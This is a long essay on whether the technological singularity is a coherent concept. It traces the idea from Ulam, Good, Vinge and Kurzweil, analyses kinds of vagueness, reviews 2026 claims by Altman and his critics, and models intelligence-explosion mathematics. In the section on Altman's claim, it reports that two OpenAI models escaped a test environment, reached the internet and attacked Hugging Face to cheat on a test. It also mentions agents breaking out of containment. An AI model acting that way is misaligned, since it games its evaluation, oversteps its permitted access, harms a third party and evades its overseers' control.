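# Is the Technological Singularity a Valid Concept? Vague Discontinuity and the Case for Concrete Risk Scenarios

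## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed break in human history that accelerating technology would cause, usually through machines more intelligent than people. The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing without bound. The best-known example in physics is the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density. An event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light from inside it can escape. Some writers on technology had the infinite quantity in mind, others the horizon, and others little more than a turning point.

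Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of that work. As a rough measure, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests in *The Singularity* (2010) that a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

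Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. It need not mean a program rewriting its own code. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which this self-improvement could happen: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it needs new factories.

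### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of a fellow mathematician who did much to found modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. He wrote that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

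Ulam's remark is one sentence long. He does not date the conversation or separate von Neumann's words from his own. He attributes the singularity to technological progress in general and does not mention superhuman machines. He also does not say what would end or what would replace it. Just before the remark, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science, so the break they had in mind may have been as much cultural as technical.

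In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and he believed that human survival depended on building one early. Chalmers lays out the reasoning. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, including one better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine the last invention that people would need to make. The argument leads to a sequence of ever better machines, provided that each one does what it is capable of. It does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so the speed of the explosion needs a separate argument.

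Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined Good's machines to von Neumann's word. Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and he wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways there:

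- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

His confidence about the date came mostly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, which three of the four routes depend on.

Vinge argued for a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such trials much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals. He called the event "a point where our models must be discarded". He had noticed the difficulty in his own field, science fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate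 carefully kept reaching a future they could not describe.

Vinge held that a singularity requires superhuman minds. He thought von Neumann seemed to have only ordinary progress in mind, which without such minds would yield just a glut of technical riches. He quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but complained that Good had stopped short of the disturbing conclusion that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

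The inventor Ray Kurzweil changed the idea again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which brought it to a mass readership. He sets the date at 2045 and expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. By then machines would be redesigning themselves so quickly that people without enhancements could not follow. He expects humanity to merge with its technology rather than be left behind, partly through tiny robots in the body and brain.

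Kurzweil expects the singularity to result from exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant factor in each period. He calculates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces his 2045 date largely to an extrapolation of hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society. The guess matters because a smooth curve does not by itself show when a break would occur.

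### Three schools

By the mid-2000s people were conflating these ideas, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil's accelerating change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do. Good and Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion school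 holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence arrives.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. For example, an engineer who has charted the price of computing for thirty years might expect the trend to continue for thirty more, with people still doing the designing. She believes in accelerating change, but her forecast doesn't include a mind smarter than a human, so she has no reason to expect a horizon or an intelligence explosion.

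The event horizon claim can also be held on its own. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, without accelerating, and overtakes human intelligence, which stays constant. Someone who expects this, and doubts that the new machines would be any quicker at improving themselves, can still believe that we cannot foresee what they would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did.

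An economic historian who thinks that progress has been slowing for decades rejects accelerating change. He may still expect an intelligence explosion once machines take over the design of machines, since that would be a new mechanism rather than a continuation of the old trend. If he also thinks that the builders will determine the first machine's goals and that its successors will keep them, he has grounds for predicting the broad outcome and need not accept the event horizon.

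Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict conditions in 2099 contradicts two of the strong claims. The strong event horizon claim allows no such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion claim holds that progress leaves the old curve as soon as faster minds take over. Kurzweil comes close to this forecaster's position. He keeps Vinge's comparison of the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole but gives up Vinge's strong claim, arguing that we can have "meaningful insights" into what lies beyond 2045, just as physicists can draw conclusions about black holes from outside.

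### What careful accounts share

If the schools can be separated so easily, the word may not refer to a single idea. Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, spent several years on this question, running conference sessions and co-editing a volume of essays in which critics answered each contribution. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that the concept is coherent. He found that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century has three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

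The finding is useful, but the agreement is looser than it sounds. Authors differ on whether what accelerates is intelligence, computation per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through a system. They also differ on whether the discontinuity lasts a few hours or decades. The agreement depends partly on who counts as "careful", since von Neumann's remark, which Eden treats as the canonical statement of discontinuity, doesn't mention superintelligence, and Sandberg's linear takeover involves no acceleration.

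Eden also found that the word covers two different prospects. In one, superintelligent machines appear and may threaten human existence. In the other, humans become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Vinge allowed for both. He called the human route "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably easier. Kurzweil's book is mainly about enhanced humans, while Good's paper is mainly about machines. People who disagree about whether to fear the singularity may therefore have different events in mind.

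Of the three elements, discontinuity is what distinguishes a singularity from fast progress with clever machines. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures the complexity of galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by the energy flowing through them relative to their mass. Chaisson finds acceleration across cosmic history and accepts superintelligence as a next step. He expects much of what the singularity's advocates expect, but he sees no reason to think that this step matters more than earlier ones, so he rejects the discontinuity and therefore the singularity.

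### Four senses of discontinuity

"Discontinuity" can mean four different things here. Three appear among the nine uses of "singularity" that Sandberg counted in the literature, and the fourth is the kind of break a statistician would look for.

In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a *blow-up*, in which a modelled quantity exceeds every finite value before some finite date. If each generation of machines took half as long to design its successor as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a few years. Chalmers reserves the "very strict" sense of singularity for such a case, and points out that the known laws of physics rule out a literal infinity. Sandberg found that few people, if any, thought infinite progress plausible.

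The statistical sense is a *jump from trend*, in which a measure moves far from what its past course would predict. For example, it would be a jump if the cost of some computation had halved every two years for decades and then fell a thousandfold in one year.

A *historical break* is the social sense, and von Neumann's: human affairs cannot continue in their earlier form.

Vinge uses the term in an epistemic sense, to mean a *prediction horizon*, a point beyond which present models of the future stop working. Unlike the other senses, this one is as much about the forecasters as about the world, and a better model might push the horizon further off.

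The differences matter because evidence for a break in one sense may be no evidence for a break in another. Kurzweil's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), tells of a man who keeps fish in a lake where the lily pads double every few days. When the pads cover less than one per cent of the water, he judges it safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. This is a complete break for the fish, but the lilies never left their trend. Kurzweil expects the singularity to be like that. He says that growth rates will stay finite and that the changes will only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". Conversely, a sudden leap in the strength of chess programs would be a jump from trend but would leave most of human life unchanged.

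Some definitions combine more than one sense of the term. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as a radical discontinuity in human history that should last a decade at most and whose outcomes are practically impossible to foresee. This definition excludes slow transformations, however deep, and fast ones that people could foresee.

### Three tests of a valid concept

Whether the singularity is a valid concept doesn't depend on whether one will happen. "Unicorn" is a valid concept, although nobody has found a unicorn. A concept needs a consistent meaning, instances that people could recognise, and some use in the task people apply it to.

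A word can have several meanings and still be used consistently, as long as speakers make clear which one they intend and don't switch in the middle of an argument. Sandberg's nine uses of "singularity" are therefore a reason to suspect that the term is used inconsistently, but they don't prove it.

A well-informed observer can recognise an instance of something only if they can tell a world in which it has happened from one in which it has not. Recognition may come late. Economists often date a recession months after it began, and this does not make "recession" a worse concept. But something must be able to settle whether the thing has happened. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, remarked on how hard it might be to recognise one.

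A term's usefulness depends on the task, which here is risk analysis: working out what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what to do about it. A clear definition may not help with that. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. The definition is easy to understand, but when he asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition, and what would follow from it, he found no answer. A vaguer term may be better at getting people to take a possibility seriously and still be of little use to an official deciding which safeguard to fund.

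## Why do critics call the discontinuity vague, and does that make the concept invalid?

Critics of the singularity often complain that nobody has explained what the break would consist of. The complaint turns up in interviews, blog posts and passing remarks in books about something else, and no single critic seems to have published it as a complete argument. Assembled from its parts, it goes like this:

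1. A singularity is, by definition, a discontinuity in human history.
2. Nobody has attached a quantity, a threshold or an observable event to that discontinuity.
3. So people cannot agree whether a singularity has happened, or which risks the word covers.
4. So anyone analysing the risks of AI should drop the concept and use concrete scenarios: accounts of a possible harm that name the actors, the AI capabilities, the causal steps, the period and the outcome.

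Advocates themselves supply the first premise. Transpolitica's definition includes a "radical discontinuity", and Eden lists discontinuity as one of his three elements. For the second premise, Sanders (2026) wrote in *Newsweek*, in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives who announce its arrival "has actually defined what they mean".

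Eden once accepted something close to the third step. By 2009 he had found that accounts of the singularity differed on whether it was an event or a period, and on whether there had been earlier ones. He could not work out which claim the critics were attacking, and the lack of agreement made him doubt that the concept was coherent. He changed his mind only after several more years of work.

The conclusion has the fewest backers. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, comes fairly close to it. He wants business owners to know what their AI systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. He is advising them to be concrete, but he doesn't ask anyone to give up the word "singularity".

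### Ambiguity, unclear borders and lack of content

"Vague" can mean at least three things, and the argument slides between them.

A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings. Two people can argue about whether a village has a bank when one means a financial institution and the other a riverbank, but the argument ends once they notice the difference.

A word has unclear borders if it has one meaning but no sharp cut-off. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and explaining what "bald" means doesn't produce one. Many men are still clearly bald or clearly not.

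A claim lacks content if nothing would count as an instance of it, or if everything would. For example, an astrologer who tells a client to expect a period of transformation cannot be wrong.

The second premise, that nobody has attached a quantity, threshold or event to the discontinuity, combines all three complaints. If there is nothing to observe, the concept lacks content. If there is a quantity but no threshold, the concept merely has unclear borders. If different writers have attached different quantities, the concept is ambiguous and the premise is false as stated, because the problem is too many quantities. Thorstad, for instance, settles on the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity in *Against the singularity hypothesis* before he criticises the idea.

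Ambiguity, unclear borders and lack of content could each explain why people disagree about whether a singularity has happened, but they would produce different kinds of disagreement. If the term is ambiguous, people who accept all the same facts give opposite verdicts. If its borders are unclear, people agree about the distant past and perhaps the distant future, but hesitate about the period in between. If it lacks content, no conceivable evidence would change anyone's verdict. The complaint that nobody knows which risks the word covers depends mostly on ambiguity, because someone afraid of superintelligent machines and someone afraid of a caste of enhanced humans both fear "the singularity".

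To be invalid, the concept of the singularity would need a serious fault, such as a lack of content or an ambiguity that speakers could not or would not clear up. Unclear boundaries are not enough. If they were, risk analysts would also have to give up "drought", "pandemic" and "recession".

### Complaints about the word

Brad Templeton, an admirer of Vinge, raised one of the earlier objections in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). He pointed out that history as Vinge imagined it has nothing like the point at zero where 1/x is undefined. He compared it to the origin of language, which was as deep a change as any Vinge imagined, because people without language could never have understood poetry, however long it was explained to them. Yet language developed continuously, and nobody could point to the second at which it became fit for Shakespeare. Templeton later added that people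 living after a singularity might not be sure exactly when it had happened.

This complaint is about unclear borders and a misleading label, not about the concept, which Templeton called important and in need of a name. His example also has clear cases on both sides, since Shakespeare wrote sonnets and apes don't.

Two of his readers gave good answers. Brian Atkins replied that if a self-improving AI reached superintelligence very quickly, people could look back and identify the period of "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". That didn't happen in 2018, but the logic is sound. How sharp the borders are depends on how fast the change happens, an empirical question the definition needn't settle in advance. Brian Hurt proposed "technological phase change", after the melting of ice. You can't predict how water will behave from the rules that describe ice, even though a block can melt gradually,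 with part of it water while the rest is still frozen. According to a comment under an essay by the futurist Max More, many enthusiasts similarly expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential.

The novelist Ramez Naam made a broader criticism in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. Naam took the mathematical term literally, as a point where a value goes from finite to infinite. He argued that AI smarter than people would not reach such a point, because being twice as smart as a human doesn't mean you can make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming intelligence would become infinite, only that it would rise to something "pretty damned high" in a short time. Naam answered that, in that case, people should stop using the word.

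That objection is weak on its own, because words borrowed from science and mathematics often lose their technical meaning and remain useful, as "revolution" did when it came to describe political upheaval. Naam's other objections are stronger. He said that people use "singularity" for very different things and then misunderstand each other, as he and Dvorsky had just done. He also thought the word had acquired a religious aura, so that people offer it as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change without saying how it would help. He called it a "very vague, very loaded term" and asked for more specific words.

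Dvorsky at first defended the word "singularity" as the name of a "social event horizon", a blind spot in our predictions. He thought the word was fine as long as people kept to that meaning, but he admitted that they didn't. He eventually agreed to retire it, partly because it describes "what we don't know rather than what we do know".

The two men also disagreed about AI, and that disagreement didn't depend on the word "singularity". Naam doubted that AI would improve itself quickly, because for many hard computing problems exponentially more processing power brings only roughly linear progress. Dvorsky thought that massive parallel computing might make up for this.

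The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided the term for much the same reasons as Naam in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that brought AI risk to a general readership. He wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses, and that it had acquired utopian and almost millenarian associations. Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote instead of an intelligence explosion and of a "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

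Bostrom complains about ambiguity and unwelcome associations, but he does not say that the concept lacks content. He can't have minded unclear borders very much, because "superintelligence" has them too, with no exact point at which a machine begins to exceed people *greatly*.

Many AI safety researchers have since moved away from the term too. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the field, says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the alignment community no longer uses it much. It lists narrower terms that have replaced it, such as hard and soft takeoff, and distinguishes a takeoff's speed from its continuity, since a continuous takeoff can still become very fast. But it warns that people have also used these terms with overlapping and changing meanings. The newer terms therefore help only if people define them and use them consistently.

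### Altman's claim and the denials

Sam Altman's announcement in July 2026 illustrates the confusion unusually well. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless* mostly about how to start a company. "This is the moment." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about it at lunch, not very seriously.

Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Elon Musk agreed that the singularity had arrived. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had spoken in May of standing in its "foothills". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

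Journalists explained Altman's claim in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which AI can improve itself, after which its progress may be difficult to control. The Week described it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement. In Turkey, Küstür (2026) noted in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* that Altman did not seem to mean the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. These are different claims, because AI could surpass people without being able to improve itself, and it could improve itself at a pace that people could follow.

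The best guide to what Altman meant is *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he had published a year before. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was already past the event horizon. But he also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In his account, wonders become routine, and then people expect them. He said AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, though life might otherwise be very different from anything before.

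This account includes neither a jump from trend nor a blow-up. Altman mentions an event horizon but then predicts what lies beyond it, so he can hardly mean a strict prediction horizon. That leaves a historical break spread over decades, which people would recognise mainly in hindsight. But such a break doesn't explain why July 2026 was "the moment". An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so someone in 1990 would also have seen a steep rise ahead and a flat stretch behind. Altman needs something besides the curve to pick out a date, and the most likely candidate is AI's growing role in AI research.

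The deniers used other criteria. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, people would lose control of an AI that also set its own goals and could sustain itself. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Marcus considered several definitions of the singularity and argued that none had been met. He said that we can still switch technology off, so it has not grown beyond human control, that people have not merged with machines, and that we can still see some way into the future. Good's definition requires AI to far surpass people at everything, but Marcus thought that systems at the time could do no more than two of the ten tasks he had once proposed as a test of whether AI is as good as the best humans. He made that count before the autumn's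 results in mathematics, so it's a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it does show what he was denying.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers suggests testing such cases by forbidding the contested word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. Without the word "singularity", Altman's claim is roughly that AI now helps to build better AI, and that this will transform the world gradually while ordinary life continues. That is compatible with Jackson's claim that AI doesn't yet choose its own goals or keep itself running. Bostrom told Business Insider that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but still cannot learn continually, which is very like the early self-improvement that Altman compares to a larva. Szczerba, also quoted in The Week, accepts one sense of the word and rejects another, allowing that a "gentler singularity" may be under way but denying that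 machines have entered a runaway cycle.

So the quarrel over the July remark was largely, but not entirely, about the word "singularity". Marcus doubts that superintelligence will come this decade, while Altman plainly expects it soon, and they would disagree about that even if neither had heard the word. At least one other dispute was only about the facts. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test for whether the singularity had begun but disagreed on whether it had been met.

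Then, in December, Altman said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported. If he was already in the singularity in July and only close to it in December, though AI had not become weaker, either he was speaking loosely or the word had changed its meaning. His remarks in the second interview hint at a change. He described starting "full" recursive self-improvement as a future decision, and wanted limits on AI's intelligence so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future". This is much closer to Vinge's horizon than to the gentle slope of 2025.

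### The case for keeping the concept

Defenders of the singularity can point to the Industrial Revolution. Historians disagree by decades about when it started and ended, and some think that growth in its early years was too slow for a revolution. The term is still useful because it clearly separates Britain in 1700 from Britain in 1900, and because it groups together changes in factories, cities, energy and work that had common causes. By this argument, a discontinuity can be spread over many years, and Templeton's continuous path is no reason to reject the concept.

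The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has a weakness. Historians named that period after seeing its results, and they could count steam engines. People who discuss the singularity mostly haven't seen its results, so they need another way to say what a clear case would look like. If they can't, the concept has a more serious problem than unclear boundaries.

Informed people reject the discontinuity for definite reasons, which suggests that the idea has content of its own. Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, so if the discontinuity added nothing to them, he would have nothing left to reject. This argument is fair but limited, because Chaisson judges importance on a cosmic scale. On that scale he could be right even if human affairs changed beyond recognition, much as the extinction of the dinosaurs was a small event for the galaxy. His denial gives the discontinuity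 content only if it means a step of unique importance in the history of the universe, which few of its defenders need to claim.

Marcus unintentionally offers better evidence. He complains that nobody has defined the singularity, then takes several definitions and finds that the world doesn't meet them. He could do this only if those definitions had content. His complaint does show that the executives were unclear about which definition they meant.

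The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes the strongest reply to the charge that nothing would count as a singularity. Twenty years earlier, he recalls, sceptics like him said they would worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AIs solved major mathematical problems, even one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By September 2026 agents had broken out, and an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Aaronson asks whether he would have agreed, had he seen the past few weeks' news twenty years ago, that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He thinks the only honest answer is yes. In his view, the singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. For example, he still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

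The advantage of this kind of test is that the sceptics chose the signs before they knew what would happen, so they can't say after each success that they had meant something harder. But the sceptics of 2006 were describing warning signs, which they said would come first and leave people time to panic. Such signs can be good evidence of a singularity without being the singularity itself. Aaronson has shown that the idea had enough content for people to name its early signs in advance, which is more than the critics allow, but he hasn't shown how to tell when the early stage has ended.

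The mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, is more specific. Writing in December, after AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settle other famous problems, he said that "the very narrow field of pure math research" had now hit the singularity. Much of what he saw was computer-checkable code that people cannot read, so most mathematicians had to wait for someone with a good AI agent to translate it. He found it hard to imagine what the field would become. His account describes both a historical break and a prediction horizon for one profession, and an observer can check whether its members still work as they did in 2024. Hurt's melting ice fits this case better than Vinge's event horizon, because the change is partial and people can reasonably disagree about how much of it must happen before the transition is complete.

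### Chalmers's version and the problem of the ladder

Another way to defend the concept is to break it into premises that can be disputed separately. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: AI that matches human intelligence, AI that exceeds it, and superintelligence. He argues that the first will exist before long, that if it does, the second will follow soon after, and that if the second does, superintelligence will follow soon after that. He concludes that there will be superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first step and up to decades for each of the others. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones, such as a war or a decision not to continue.

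Critics who reject the conclusion now have to say which step fails. They might deny that human-level AI is possible, that it could build anything better than itself, or that the improvements would continue. These are factual disagreements. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the idea as a similar conditional: if AI reaches the human level, it will be able to develop AI that surpasses it.

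Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney would object to dividing intelligence into levels at all. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can manage, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If they are right, "human-level" and "above human level" may not refer to anything.

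This is the best version of the charge that the concept lacks content, but it has two answers. First, a machine that fit Good's definition would far surpass every person at *every* intellectual activity. It would be ahead however we weighed those activities against each other, so we could recognise it without a single scale of intelligence. Second, Chalmers says his argument doesn't need a general scale either. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with more still, and other abilities we care about that tend to rise with it. Skill at AI research might be such a capacity, but that is an empirical question.

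The objection still weakens the concept somewhat. Good's machine is a clear case, but until it exists there may be a long period in which AI proves great theorems and fails at something simple. During that period, people who weigh the tasks differently will disagree about whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, and none of them need be mistaken. Without a single scale of intelligence, the concept has a very wide range of borderline cases, though it still has meaning.

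All of Chalmers's premises could hold in a world where AI progressed steadily from human level to superintelligence over forty years, without a break in any trend. His argument is clear partly because he says so little about a discontinuity. The more closely a defender of the singularity follows him, the less the concept differs from the arrival of superintelligence, and the less it needs a separate name.

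### Which faults survive

The singularity's borders remain unclear, but this is mostly harmless. A court could not apply a law written to take effect when the singularity began. But legislators routinely solve this kind of problem by choosing a line, as they do for the voting age.

The charge that the concept has no content fails against most stated definitions, but it has more force against how some people use the word. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. On Altman's account, normal life isn't evidence against the singularity either, because wonders quickly become routine. A decade without progress would contradict his smooth curve, so the account isn't empty. But it is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish being in his singularity from being just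 before it.

Ambiguity is what harms the concept. In principle a precise definition would fix this, and several writers have tried to supply one. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in a finite time. The paper recommends the strong definition to avoid false alarms, because a world that met it would also meet all the others. But physics appears to rule out such a world, so the strong definition avoids false alarms only because nothing could meet it.

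In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) adds another meaning, a break in society that people cause by expecting the technological threshold, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. The distinction is useful because such a break could happen even if the threshold were never reached. But the added meaning also makes "the singularity" more ambiguous to people who haven't read the paper.

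The critics are right that people cannot settle whether the singularity has happened while they mean different things by it, but that doesn't make the concept invalid or mean that scenarios must replace it. People can remove the ambiguity by specifying "a prediction horizon" or "a historical break in mathematics", without describing any scenario. Scenarios can also be badly specified. Jedlička complains that recent accounts of gradual human disempowerment leave out organised resistance and social conflict, so whole societies slide into catastrophe with little opposition.

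*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a singularity deserves discussion even if its probability is very low, because so much would be at stake. The reasoning is good, but risk analysts can't apply it until they define the term. If one analyst puts the chance of a singularity by 2045 at one per cent and another puts it at ninety, they may disagree profoundly about AI, or they may just be using different definitions. The first may mean machines that escape all human control, and the second may mean AI that leaves mathematicians with nothing to prove.

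## Can the discontinuity be given an exact mathematical meaning?

The blow-up is the easiest of the four senses of discontinuity to make exact. In a blow-up, a quantity passes every finite value before some finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out when recursive self-improvement could produce one.

### Growth that reaches infinity

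Let A stand for the capability of an AI system, leaving aside for now how anyone would measure it. If AI helps to improve AI, the speed at which A grows depends on how large A already is. Economists usually write this as

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the growth of A per unit of time, k sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is below 0, growth slows down as A rises. If r is 0, A grows by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. The table shows four cases in which A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

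| r | A after t years | At 0.5 years | At 0.9 years | At 0.99 years | At 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | no finite value |

The doubling times explain the last row. When r is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so infinitely many doublings take forever. When r is 2, the first three doublings take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and infinitely many fit into a single year. Lowering r towards 1 only postpones the blow-up. When r is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and A blows up after ten years.

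Recent models of self-improvement often derive r from the economics of research. In one version that Ord describes, AI systems can already do research as well as people, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. But researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many get less than twice as much done. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In this model r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A blow-up requires λ to be larger than β. Ord notes that this would be an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the researchers would become more numerous but not cleverer.

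Nothing guarantees that real feedback follows a power of A, so Ord replaces kA^r with a general function f(A), which must stay positive. At capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total time that the climb takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A blows up if this total is finite, and otherwise it doesn't.

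If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. But A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the doubling times (0.69 years, then 0.41, then 0.29) shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

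Modelling feedback only with powers of A misses this possibility, because every power that gives faster-than-exponential growth also gives a blow-up. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, though he admits that few functions fall in this gap. The gap still matters for interpreting data. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would outgrow every exponential without ever blowing up.

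### Two forecasts of infinity

The best-known blow-up forecast was about human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population and found that the curve went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It was almost exactly the r = 2 case, in which each doubling takes half the remaining time. In 1960 the population was doubling about every thirty years. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

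There were just over eight billion people on 13 November 2026, the date von Foerster had predicted for doomsday. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the fit left an error of five and a half years either way. But the formula was serious, and its forecasts stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

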